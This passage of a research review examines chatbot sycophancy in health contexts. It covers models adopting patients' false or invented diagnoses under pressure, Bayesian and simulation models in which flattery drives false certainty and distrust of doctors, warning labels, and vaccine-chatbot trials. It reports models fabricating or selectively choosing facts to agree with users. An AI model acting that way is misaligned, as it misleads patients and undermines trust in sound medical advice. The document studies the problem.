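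But the participants had formed their leanings minutes earlier and had little reason to defend them. A woman who has believed for ten years that a hospital covered up its mistake has much more reason to defend her belief. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects where people's identities are involved. Convergence is also not always an improvement. If a chatbot moved a trusting patient and a suspicious one towards each other, one of them might be moving away from the truth about their hospital.

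### Whether chatbots accept a false diagnosis

Riley had no sign of Richter's transformation, so a chatbot that agreed with his self-diagnosis would have been wrong. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) opens with his case and tests nine models on the same kind of mistake. In each test, a model read one of 1,391 written cases and listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another AI model then played the patient and, over three turns, insisted on a different diagnosis without adding any symptoms.

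The models adopted the patient's false belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the false diagnosis was close to the correct one. Some models accepted diseases that the researchers had made up.

| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient suggested a plausible but wrong one | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
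| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models in the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT, were fairly good at rejecting the patient's plausible suggestion, adopting it in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations respectively. More often, they abandoned their own answer for a third diagnosis that nobody had mentioned. On cases written in the style of medical exams, both models' accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points after three turns of pressure. MedGemma, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, was more stable than the original but still accepted an invented disease about a quarter of the time.

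The researchers also varied the patient's manner. One patient cited websites, another cited a different AI, and a third was afraid of a serious diagnosis. On average, models adopted these patients' beliefs 12.6% to 21.9% of the time. A fourth patient claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of doctors dismissing them, and models adopted this patient's belief 43.0% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9.3% of conversations.

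That fourth patient is the closest these tests come to a distrustful user. The result suggests that a grievance against doctors can make a chatbot less accurate, but the patient always claimed to have a rare disease as well, so either could be the cause. Real patients with such a history are sometimes right, and a good doctor would reassess them, but reassessing the same symptoms shouldn't lead to a diagnosis of a disease that doesn't exist.

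Whether a chatbot agrees with a false claim also depends on when the user raises it. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials of five models that anyone can download. Models endorsed a false medical claim in 2.5% of trials when the user included it in the opening question, but gave in 7.0% of the time when the user objected after a correct answer. Distrustful users are especially likely to object, so tests that ask each question only once probably make chatbots look safer for such users than they are.

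Models were more likely to accept a falsehood when the user cited several fake sources for it in the opening question. When the user cited them in a later objection, models were less likely to accept it, apparently because they examined the supposed evidence more closely. Users who said they were physicians most often got a model to abandon a correct answer.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. The five models gave in to objections between 0.4% and 14.1% of the time, and the medical question affected the rate even more than the model did. SycEval, a 2025 test that Iyer summarises, classified 58% of interactions with older models as sycophantic, including cases in which the user was right and the chatbot correctly changed its answer.

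### Suspicions about doctors and officials

Far fewer tests check whether a chatbot will agree that doctors are hiding a patient's rare disease than whether it will agree that the patient has one. *CLINIC* (2025), a set of tests for medical language models in several languages, includes questions based on anti-vaccine beliefs, chemtrails and the claim that fluoride is a brain toxin. Some are written in the voice of a doctor and others in the voice of a lay person, who might say they heard that vaccines don't work and ask the model to agree. Distrustful people often hold these beliefs, but a model could reject them all and still agree that the health agency is corrupt.

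Political tests come closer to measuring whether chatbots agree with a user's suspicions. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, found that the chatbots tended to adopt the user's political framing. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored a user's political views more when they could accurately infer them from the conversation. A user who has complained about the health department for an hour has made those views easy to infer. The chatbot could plausibly then describe the department's next decision in more hostile terms, though neither project tested this.

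A good test would include both true and false accusations, so that a model would fail if it endorsed every suspicion or rejected every one. If all the accusations were false, a model that rejected every suspicion would get full marks.

### Whether users want agreement, and what developers have changed

If people prefer chatbots that agree with them, a company that makes its product more critical may lose customers. Cheng and colleagues think this gives developers little incentive to reduce sycophancy. In their study, participants' average rating of their willingness to return was 13% higher for the flattering model. Fortune (2026) misreported this as a 13% difference in the number of people who would return.

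Conlon and Schwardmann's results complicate this argument. Their participants found the more agreeable chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that last difference could be due to chance. These findings don't really conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared agreement with disapproval, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that already agreed a fair amount with one that agreed even more. People seem to like agreement up to roughly the level ordinary chatbots already provide. If so, companies have little commercial reason to make chatbots more sycophantic, but some reason not to make them much less so.

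In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days after users complained that the chatbot praised almost anything. The company said it had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which had probably weakened its safeguards against sycophancy. It promised to test for the problem before future releases and to delay a launch if necessary.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Many users disliked the new model's colder manner. OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again and made GPT-5 friendlier, and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. An increase was a risk because other researchers have found that training models to be warmer makes them validate false beliefs more often.

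Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including several released in 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend in either direction since 2024. Developers may have removed the most embarrassing praise without changing which arguments their chatbots give. If so, they left the more important problem in place, because in experiments by Rathje and colleagues it was the selection of facts that made political views more extreme.

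Some remedies change the model's input. O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute reduced agreement by turning the user's statement into a question. "My doctor is hiding the side effects" would become "Is my doctor hiding the side effects?", which doesn't reveal the answer the user expects. When Ping and colleagues put the verified medical answer in the system prompt, models still abandoned a correct answer in 6.3% of trials when the user objected, compared with 7.8% without it. So connecting a hospital's chatbot to reliable guidelines wouldn't guarantee that it sticks to them.

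Warning users about sycophancy looks less promising. Manoranjan and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

### From a grievance to an institution

A patient's complaint about a hospital resembles the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, in that the chatbot gets only one side of the story. In their experiments, flattering replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often than critical ones did. If a surgeon cancels an operation at the last minute, a sycophantic chatbot might agree with the patient that the surgeon doesn't care, without mentioning that there could have been an emergency in another theatre. The patient might then be less willing to go back, much as the participants were less willing to repair a friendship.

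It is reasonable to worry that chatbots that agree with users will deepen distrust of institutions, but the experiments don't establish this. A friend is one person, whereas a hospital employs thousands, and a patient can stop trusting one surgeon without expecting the rest to be dishonest. Most people also thought the user was wrong in the imagined disputes, while a patient with a complaint may well be right.

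The political experiments don't measure distrust of institutions any more directly. Someone can favour universal healthcare and think the health department is incompetent, so a stronger opinion on the policy is weak evidence of how much they trust the people who would run it. For entrenched distrust, the rise in certainty may matter more than the rise in extremity, because greater certainty could make a person less willing to listen to anyone who disagrees.

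All the experiments with human participants also used short conversations, often with a chatbot that had no prior information about the user, whereas Riley consulted his AI tools for months. The Penn State findings suggest that a chatbot may agree more when it has more information about the user, but longer use would also give the user more chances to notice its mistakes.

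## A mathematical account of how agreement deepens distrust

Experiments with short conversations can't show how months of agreement from a chatbot affect a belief, but researchers can use a mathematical model to calculate the effect on someone who reasons perfectly. Even that person could become almost certain of something false if they didn't know how readily the chatbot agrees. The published models of chatbot agreement concern belief in a claim, but the same calculation, applied to trust in a doctor, shows how a stronger belief can lower that trust.

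### Five replies that agree

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds. Even odds, or 1 to 1, mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Evidence that is equally probable either way multiplies the odds by 1, so it changes nothing.

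Suppose a patient gives even odds to the claim "my doctors are wrong about this treatment" (the numbers here are illustrative). The patient raises the suspicion with a chatbot five times, and it agrees every time. The patient takes the chatbot for an impartial adviser that is right two times in three. Such an adviser would agree with probability 2/3 if the doctors were wrong and 1/3 if they were right, so each reply doubles the odds. After five replies, the odds are 32 to 1, a probability of 97%.

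Now suppose the patient knows that the chatbot agrees automatically 60% of the time and answers impartially the other 40%. It will agree 87% of the time if the doctors are wrong and 73% of the time if they are right. Each agreeing reply multiplies the odds that the doctors are wrong by 1.18, so five of them raise the patient's belief that the doctors are wrong to 70%. If the patient knows that the chatbot always agrees, its replies carry no information and the belief stays at 50%.

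The patient who reached 97% did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed the chatbot was impartial. If the doctors are right, an impartial chatbot would agree with the patient five times in a row in only one conversation in 243, so to the patient it seems reasonable to rule out coincidence. But a chatbot that agrees automatically 60% of the time, and is impartial otherwise, would do so in about one conversation in five.

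Disagreement from such a chatbot is much stronger evidence than agreement, and one contradiction outweighs four agreeing replies. Politeness never leads it to contradict the patient, so a contradiction halves the odds that the patient is right, exactly as one from an impartial adviser would.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) covers the general case, where a person thinks a source is informative only some of the time. If the source's other messages carry no information, the person should react less to each message, like the patient who multiplies by 1.18 instead of 2.

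### What the belief does to trust in a doctor

The patient now sees a new doctor for a second opinion. The patient thinks the doctor is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. The doctor says the treatment is right.

A patient who is 97% sure that the treatment is wrong would expect a reliable doctor to recommend it only about 12% of the time, and a doctor who tosses a coin to recommend it 50% of the time. Hearing the recommendation therefore lowers the patient's confidence that the doctor is reliable from 50% to 20%. A patient who is 50% sure that the treatment is wrong would expect both kinds of doctor to recommend it equally often, so the recommendation wouldn't change their trust.

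| What the patient assumes about the chatbot | Belief that the treatment is wrong after five replies | The same belief after the new doctor disagrees | Belief that the new doctor is reliable, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is impartial | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| It agrees regardless 60% of the time | 70% | 50% | 41% |
| It always agrees | 50% | 30% | 50% |

The doctor gives the same advice in every row. It persuades the undecided patient without reducing their trust in the doctor, but the confident patient barely changes their mind and concludes that the doctor is probably incompetent. The confident patient would then also give less weight to the doctor's opinion on an unrelated question. It would multiply their odds by about 1.4, compared with 2.3 before the disagreement.

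If the doctor had agreed with the confident patient, trust would have risen to 64%. This may partly explain why participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the flattering chatbot more.

Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish between waiting to see whether a source turns out to be right and checking it against what one already believes. A patient can only do the second until a treatment has had time to work or fail. They focus on a model by the philosopher Eric Olsson, in which people revise their beliefs and their trust together. They call some earlier results for this model "disastrous", although their own simulations were somewhat more encouraging.

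Olsson's model also allows for sources that are usually wrong, which is how a dishonest institution would look to someone it was deceiving. Suppose the patient thinks the new doctor is either reliable or a liar who tells the truth only 10% of the time. After the disagreement, the confident patient's trust in the doctor falls to 12%, and the patient remains 97% sure that the treatment is wrong. The patient will then take whatever the doctor says next as evidence for the opposite. A consistent person can therefore take an official denial as a sign of guilt.

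*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) calls this "anti-updating" and links it to the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it contradicts. In its simulations, people mistrusted evidence from anyone whose beliefs differed from their own, and they formed factions that disagreed about several unrelated subjects.

If the treatment really is wrong, the patient has good reason to doubt a doctor who recommends it. The arithmetic is the same whether the 97% came from sound evidence or from flattery. The calculation covers only one doctor, not a whole hospital.

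### Simulated conversations

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, applied Bayes' rule to much longer conversations. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work. He had never been mentally ill, but a few weeks later he was convinced that the universe around him was false. The researchers' own illustration is less exotic. A user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and begins at 50%. In the simulation, the truth is that they are safe. Each round has four steps:

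1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π (pi), it chooses whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
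4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy parameter π ranges from 0, where the chatbot is impartial, to 1, where it always flatters the user. The chatbot never tries to lead her to a particular conclusion. In the basic version of the model, the user is naive, meaning that she assumes π is 0.

Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a rise in the user's confidence in the false claim during the conversation. The spiral is catastrophic if, within 100 rounds, her confidence reaches 99%, a level at which a real person might cancel a vaccination appointment. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π.

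With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. They were significantly more common even when π was 0.1, and they happened in half of all conversations when π was 1. Users tended to become nearly certain of either the truth or the falsehood. A chatbot that made up facts at random also misled some users, but significantly fewer at every level, so the harm came partly from making up facts that fit the user's opinion.

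Under these settings, each fact supporting the false claim multiplies a naive user's odds on it by 1.5, so she reaches 99% confidence once she has heard twelve more facts for it than against it. At 50%, she voices each opinion equally often, so half of the flattery supports the truth, and she tends to drift towards it. But a user who is almost convinced of the falsehood voices it nearly every time, so the flattery nearly always supports it. If π exceeds one in six, she then hears more facts for the falsehood than against it, which sustains her belief. A chatbot that would usually lead an undecided person to the truth could therefore keep someone with entrenched distrust from changing their mind.

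It isn't clear what value of π real chatbots have. Chandra and colleagues cite SycEval for a range of 50–70%, but that test also counted justified changes of answer. Conlon and Schwardmann found that 62% of the considerations in an ordinary chatbot's replies were supportive. If an impartial adviser would have split them evenly, that corresponds to a π of about 0.24, which is still above one in six.

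The threshold also depends on how consistently the evidence points towards the truth. If 80% of the facts did so instead of 60%, a false belief would sustain itself only when π exceeded 0.375. Flattery should therefore do most harm on questions where the evidence is mixed, as it often is when a patient asks whether a particular doctor made a mistake.

### Limiting the chatbot to true statements

Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies. One stopped the chatbot from inventing facts but still let it choose which true fact to report, which amounts to paltering. Catastrophic spirals became much less common, but they still increased with π and were significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot even when π was 0.1.

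The remedy helps because the chatbot sometimes has no fact that supports the false claim. With two facts to choose from, it can find one 64% of the time. The false belief now sustains itself only when π exceeds about 0.42.

But the remedy looks better than it is because the chatbot has only two facts to choose from. With ten, it could find a suitable one more than 99% of the time, and the restriction would hardly matter. A real chatbot that searches the web has thousands. Requiring it to cite genuine sources would prevent it from inventing facts, but on a well-documented subject it might do little to stop it from selecting the suitable ones.

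### Warning the user

The other remedy was to tell the user about sycophancy. The warned user knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then revises her beliefs about both π and vaccines as the conversation goes on.

Warning users helped a great deal. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the scale on the chart of spirals runs only to 1.5% for warned users, compared with 60% for naive users. Warned users still spiraled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 the rate declined, because constant flattery is easy to detect.

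For a perfect reasoner, the warning nearly solves the problem of false certainty. Chandra and colleagues stress that it doesn't eliminate the problem, and that a tiny increase matters when a billion people use chatbots, but no source could bring the rate of false certainty to zero. Someone who starts at even odds and understands the source perfectly can still see a run of misleading evidence, and has up to about a 1% chance of becoming 99% sure of something false. Averaged over all values of π, the warned user's chance stays within that limit.

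When π is high, the warned user learns to ignore the chatbot and stays near 50%. A patient in that position hasn't spiralled, but still thinks the doctors are as likely to be wrong as right.

Surprisingly, warned users were more likely to spiral with a chatbot that reported only true facts than with one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selective use of true facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

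Real people seem to benefit much less from warnings than the simulated user. Torres eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him, but his delusion continued. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people, who each discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some participants saw no label, some saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, and others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. One version of the warning also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

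Telling participants that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The warnings about agreement lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but they didn't reliably make participants less sure that they were in the right or more willing to make amends. The results don't rule out a small reduction in certainty, up to about 0.2 standard deviations. In terms of the worked example, participants behaved like someone who learns that the chatbot agrees regardless but still nearly doubles the odds. The experiment measured trust in the chatbot and judgements about a quarrel, not views of institutions.

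A more specific warning may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out an AI agent's manipulative tactics. The interface reduced how far participants' beliefs shifted, and they trusted the agent less than people who learned of its hidden incentive afterwards. But trust in AI in general fell in both groups, and an agent with a hidden incentive differs from one that merely agrees too much.

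### Guessing a rule with a chatbot's help

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, makes a similar argument and tests it on people. If a chatbot draws its examples from the world at random, a user who applies Bayes' rule will approach the truth. If it instead picks examples as though the user's guess were correct, and the user doesn't realise this, each example seems to confirm the guess, so the user grows more confident without learning anything.

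Averages can hide this. Suppose 100 patients all think there is a 50% chance that their doctors are wrong. Fifty happen to voice suspicion of the doctors to an agreeable chatbot, and the other fifty voice confidence in them. Everyone becomes surer of what they said, but the group's average belief remains 50%, so a survey that reported only the average would show no change.

For the experiment, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might then see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

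The researchers recruited 557 people and gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess while obeying the rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

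People using the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident, although almost none of them found the rule. People given random sequences found it about five times as often. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to validate their thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule, so the ordinary chatbot's poor result evidently didn't depend on lavish praise.

The evidence for an effect on confidence is stronger than the evidence for an effect on discovery. The difference in discovery rates between people shown sequences that fitted their guess and people shown sequences that contradicted it could be due to chance, but the gap between the ordinary chatbot and random numbers is far too large to be. People in the random group were also more likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating. Most of those who stayed did not find the rule, so their loss of confidence was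 appropriate.

The chatbot could mislead people here without saying anything false. Something similar could happen to a patient who suspects that a hospital hides its mistakes and asks a chatbot for examples of hospitals doing so. The examples may all be real, but they would exist whether or not this hospital was honest. A better test would be to check whether the hospital told the affected patients about each error it recorded last year.

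However, solving a number puzzle is very different from holding a grievance. The median participant finished in under six minutes, and participants had no prior opinion about the rule or reason to care about it. The experiment measured their confidence in a guess, not their trust in anyone. People with strong prior beliefs might be harder to sway in either direction.

### Whether users already allow for flattery

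The naive user in these models has not noticed that chatbots tend to agree with their users. Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that an ordinary chatbot brought people's decisions closer together, model users who have noticed this tendency to agree.

In the model, the chatbot has an honest estimate of the best answer and shifts it towards the user's leaning by an amount β (beta). The user estimates how large this shift will be and subtracts it. If the user's estimate is right on average, the shift cancels out, and two people who start on opposite sides both move towards the honest estimate. They end up further apart only if the actual shift exceeds the one they expected by more than half the original distance between them.

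Conlon and Schwardmann's data fit this fairly well. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual weakened the convergence. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than those who used it less, as they would if experience taught them how much to allow for its sycophancy. But the researchers call their analysis of the causes exploratory, and frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

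The two models lead to different conclusions mainly because they describe flattery differently. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, every message still contains the honest estimate, and a user who knows the size of the slant can recover that estimate. A reply like "your doctor is probably right, though your worry is understandable" resembles this kind of flattery. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a flattering reply can replace the honest fact entirely, much like a list of drug scandals with nothing on the other side, and even experienced users can't recover what the chatbot left out.

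### Replies that aren't independent

The patient in the worked example also treats five replies as five separate pieces of evidence. But if the chatbot gave the same answer each time based on the same two studies, its replies should together count as roughly one piece, even if the chatbot is impartial. The odds would then be 2 to 1, a probability of 67% rather than 97%.

People probably do make this mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, cites earlier work on radiologists reading X-rays with AI help. A model based loosely on Bayes' rule fitted the radiologists' judgements better than several alternatives, once the researchers assumed that the radiologists ignored the overlap between pieces of evidence. In the study's own experiment, however, two other models matched participants' average behaviour more closely,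 which suggests that Bayes' rule is more useful for working out what people should conclude than for predicting what they will.

### Agreement that grows

In both the worked example and the simulations, the chatbot agrees at a constant rate, but the rate varies in real chatbots. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues found in *Ask don't tell* that the user's phrasing affects how often a chatbot agrees. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models became significantly more likely to adopt a user's view over ten rounds of objections, particularly when the objections drew heavily on the user's own experience.

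Memory can make sycophancy worse. Many chatbots now store notes about a user and use them in later conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems with simulated users who held scientific, medical or moral misconceptions. Sycophancy was up to 40% higher than when the models were given the earlier conversation itself. The main cause seemed to be that the systems saved the user's mistaken statements and discarded the corrections.

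A patient who learned the chatbot's habits early would then be relying on an outdated estimate. Suppose the patient still thinks it agrees regardless of the truth 60% of the time, but the actual figure has risen to 90%. After five agreeing replies, the patient is 70% confident that the doctors are wrong, as before, when the evidence justifies only 54%. If the doctors are right, the chance of getting five such replies has risen from 21% to 71%.

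In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for a feedback loop in real conversations. They analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. An AI classifier labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the users influenced the chatbots.

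Users' delusional messages strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest cumulative effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot lacks this effect because it responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced. A real chatbot that has already endorsed a suspicion may keep endorsing it after the user begins to have doubts.

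These findings show which messages tended to follow which, so they can't establish that the chatbots caused the delusions. Many participants came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, and many believed a chatbot was conscious. The logs provide little evidence of how often such loops occur, or whether they occur with ordinary suspicions about a hospital.

### Other sources and outside checks

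The simulated user has nobody else to ask, but a real patient can have a test, and a good test can undo much of the effect of flattery. For example, a scan result that is 19 times as probable if the doctors are right as if they are wrong would bring the patient who reached 97% down to 63%, and the one who reached 70% down to 11%.

But the scan has this effect only if the patient trusts whoever carried it out. If the patient thinks there is an even chance that the hospital's report is worthless, the same result lowers the patient's confidence only from 97% to 92%. Blood tests and scans also failed to change Joe Riley's belief in his self-diagnosis, though his reasons may have had little to do with distrust of the laboratory.

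The assumption of a single source is therefore more realistic for people who distrust their doctors than for people who trust them. A doctor, a hospital and a health agency may all offer to correct the chatbot, but someone with entrenched distrust gives them so little weight that the chatbot is in effect the only source. An outside check would influence such a person more if it came from somebody they still trusted, such as a specialist with no connection to the hospital or a relative who is a nurse.

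## Vaccine chatbots for hesitant adults and parents

A chatbot may help a distrustful person just by getting them to talk to a professional they still trust. Vaccines are a good subject for testing this because researchers can record what people believe and whether they consult a professional or book an appointment. In one of three randomised trials, a chatbot did no better than an official web page. In another, parents with access to one were almost four times as likely to book or obtain a vaccination. In the third, the only one to measure trust in an institution as an outcome, a chatbot programme raised trust in the government's vaccine information but didn't make people less hesitant.

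The first two trials were about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes nearly all cervical cancers and some cancers of the throat and genitals. Children usually get the vaccine at around 11 to 13, so it is mostly their parents who decide.

### Three minutes with a chatbot or an official page

*Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2025 study of 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Each had a child old enough for the HPV vaccine who, as far as the parent knew, hadn't had it. On average, parents put their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

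A week or more later, the researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group received no message, and another read about 600 words on HPV from their own country's health authorities. The other two talked to GPT-4o, which was instructed to persuade them and was given the reason for hesitating that each parent had rated most important. One version wrote in its usual style, with long replies and bullet points. The other kept to three short, conversational sentences at a time. Reading and chatting both had to last at least three minutes.

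The table shows how much higher each group's intention was than that of the parents who received no message.

| Group | Parents assigned | Gave no rating afterwards | Immediate gain, in points | Gain at 15 days | Gain at 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 324 | 10% | – | – | – |
| Official materials | 325 | 13% | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 324 | 19% | 12.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
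| Chatbot, short replies | 324 | 19% | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The immediate effect sizes (d) were 0.53 for the official materials, 0.48 for the usual chatbot and 0.33 for the chatbot with short replies, which did significantly worse than the materials. Parents found the usual chatbot more empathetic than the official materials and spent about a minute longer with it, but their intention did not rise any more than with the materials.

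By 45 days, only the official materials still had a statistically significant effect. However, the chatbots' remaining gains of 3 to 4 points were not significantly smaller than the materials' 5.9 points, so the conversations may have had a small lasting effect that the trial could not detect. Penn LDI's *How the U.S. Can Regulate AI Without Stifling Health Care Innovation*, which notes that the trial appeared in JAMA Network Open in June 2026, says the chatbot's effect faded while that of the materials held. This matches the significance tests but overstates the difference.

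None of the approaches clearly increased vaccination. By 45 days, parents reported that 82 children had received at least one dose, too few for a precise comparison. Compared with no message, the usual chatbot could have done anything from slightly reducing the odds of vaccination to more than tripling them. The conversations also didn't raise intentions to vaccinate against flu or COVID-19, or reduce general hesitancy about childhood vaccines, so any effect was limited to one vaccine.

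The trial would have looked like a success for AI if it had included only the chatbots and the group with no message. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," the senior researcher, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026). The lead researcher, Neil Sehgal, says in TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* that he doubts that every hesitant parent would choose to spend three minutes on a CDC page, which is a point in the chatbot's favour. The trial made both groups pay attention, so it can't show which format people would stay with at home.

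A larger American trial gave similar results. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* describes an October 2025 experiment with 7,368 people who had either unvaccinated children of eligible age or no children yet. Everyone's intention to vaccinate started below 75 out of 100. A dialogue with GPT-4 Turbo raised intention by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. A CDC brochure raised it by 8.0 and 5.5 points, and the differences between the dialogue and the brochure could be due to chance. The chatbot produced more increases of over 30 points, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results.

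The CDC's brochure worked even though the health secretary had already replaced the agency's vaccine advisers by October 2025. Participants apparently didn't dismiss information just because it came from an agency in the middle of a political fight. Either most of them still trusted the CDC on this vaccine, or the information persuaded them regardless of who had written it. The trial's main results concern intentions, so they can't show which explanation is right.

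In the experiments on unfolding conspiracy theories, by contrast, a chatbot clearly outperformed a list of facts. The results probably differ because people's reasons for believing in a conspiracy vary much more than parents' worries about the HPV vaccine. Sehgal and colleagues' participants gave the most weight to side effects, the view that vaccination is a family decision, and the fact that their child wasn't sexually active. A well-written leaflet can answer at least the common factual questions, so tailoring the answer adds less than it does for conspiracy beliefs.

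### Who left the trial, and whether trust made a difference

In Sehgal and colleagues' trial, 125 of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot gave no rating afterwards, compared with 76 of the 649 in the other two groups. If the most suspicious parents quit when they saw a chatbot, the remaining ratings would make it look more persuasive than it was.

The parents who gave no rating were slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general, scoring 3.57 on a six-point scale against 3.41 for the rest. They also used AI less often. But they had almost the same intention to give the HPV vaccine and the same average trust in their public health agency, 3.1 out of 5. The similarity in intention and trust is mildly reassuring, but the comparison combines all four groups. If the parents who left the chatbot groups were unusually distrustful and those who left the other groups were unusually trusting, the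 differences could cancel out in the averages.

Some may also have left because the chatbot was slow. It could take up to 30 seconds to reply, and the instructions suggested refreshing the page if nothing appeared. The researchers had also assigned parents to groups before the second survey opened, so some of the 201 may never have learned which group they were in.

The researchers estimated the missing ratings from what they knew about each parent. Other methods of handling the missing ratings gave slightly smaller effects but the same ranking of the three approaches. All these methods assume that parents who left would have responded much like similar parents who stayed, which is doubtful for anyone who left because they disliked the chatbot.

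The October 2025 trial suggests that participants dropped out because they objected to the vaccine message, or tired of it, rather than because they objected to the chatbot. About 12% left the chatbot conversation about vaccines and 14% left the brochure, but only 5% left a chatbot conversation on an unrelated topic. The parents who are hardest for any vaccine campaign to reach may therefore be missing from both vaccine groups.

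Sehgal and colleagues also asked participants before the conversation how much they trusted the national public health agency. An early version of their paper reported no evidence that this trust changed the chatbot's effect. The later version leaves out trust in the agency. It tests 13 other characteristics, including trust in AI, and finds that none clearly changed the chatbot's effect.

Even the early result provides little evidence about distrustful parents. The trial was too small to detect anything but a large difference. The researchers also compared parents who rated their trust above 4 out of 5 with everyone else, which grouped people with no trust with people who had a fair amount. They didn't ask about trust again after the conversation, so the trial can't show whether either the chatbot or the official text changed it.

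The chatbot may not have had much chance to address distrust. It began with the reason for hesitating that the parent had rated highest, from a list that included side effects, the child's age and the vaccine's newness. The list also included "not believing in vaccinations", which had an average importance of 32 out of 100, but it didn't include distrust of the health agency or the manufacturer. A parent who thought the agency was hiding injuries would have had to write that under "other" or bring it up in the conversation.

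### Two weeks of access in Chinese schools

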